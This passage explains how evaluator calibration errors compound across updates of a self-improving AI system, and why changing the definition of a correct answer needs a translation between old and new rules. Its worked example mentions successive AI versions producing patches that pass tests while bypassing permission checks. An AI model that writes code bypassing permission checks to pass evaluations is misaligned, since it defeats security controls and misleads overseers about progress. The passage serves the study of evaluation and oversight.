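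Errors also build up if developers calibrate each new evaluator only against the previous one. With an independent error of 7 points at each update, the typical error after ten updates is $7\sqrt{10}\approx 22$ points. Developers can avoid this buildup by calibrating every evaluator against the same human-marked items, but those items will become less like the system's current work over time.

Calibration is not enough if the new evaluator changes what counts as a correct answer. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* requires either a common definition of the task or an explicit translation between the old and new definitions. Suppose the old rule accepts any patch that passes its tests, and the new rule also rejects patches that bypass a permission check. If the developers have saved the old patches, they can check them for both properties and apply either rule to every version.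 They may find that version 10 fixes more bugs than version 1 but also bypasses more permission checks. To judge whether that is progress, someone has to decide how much the permission checks matter.
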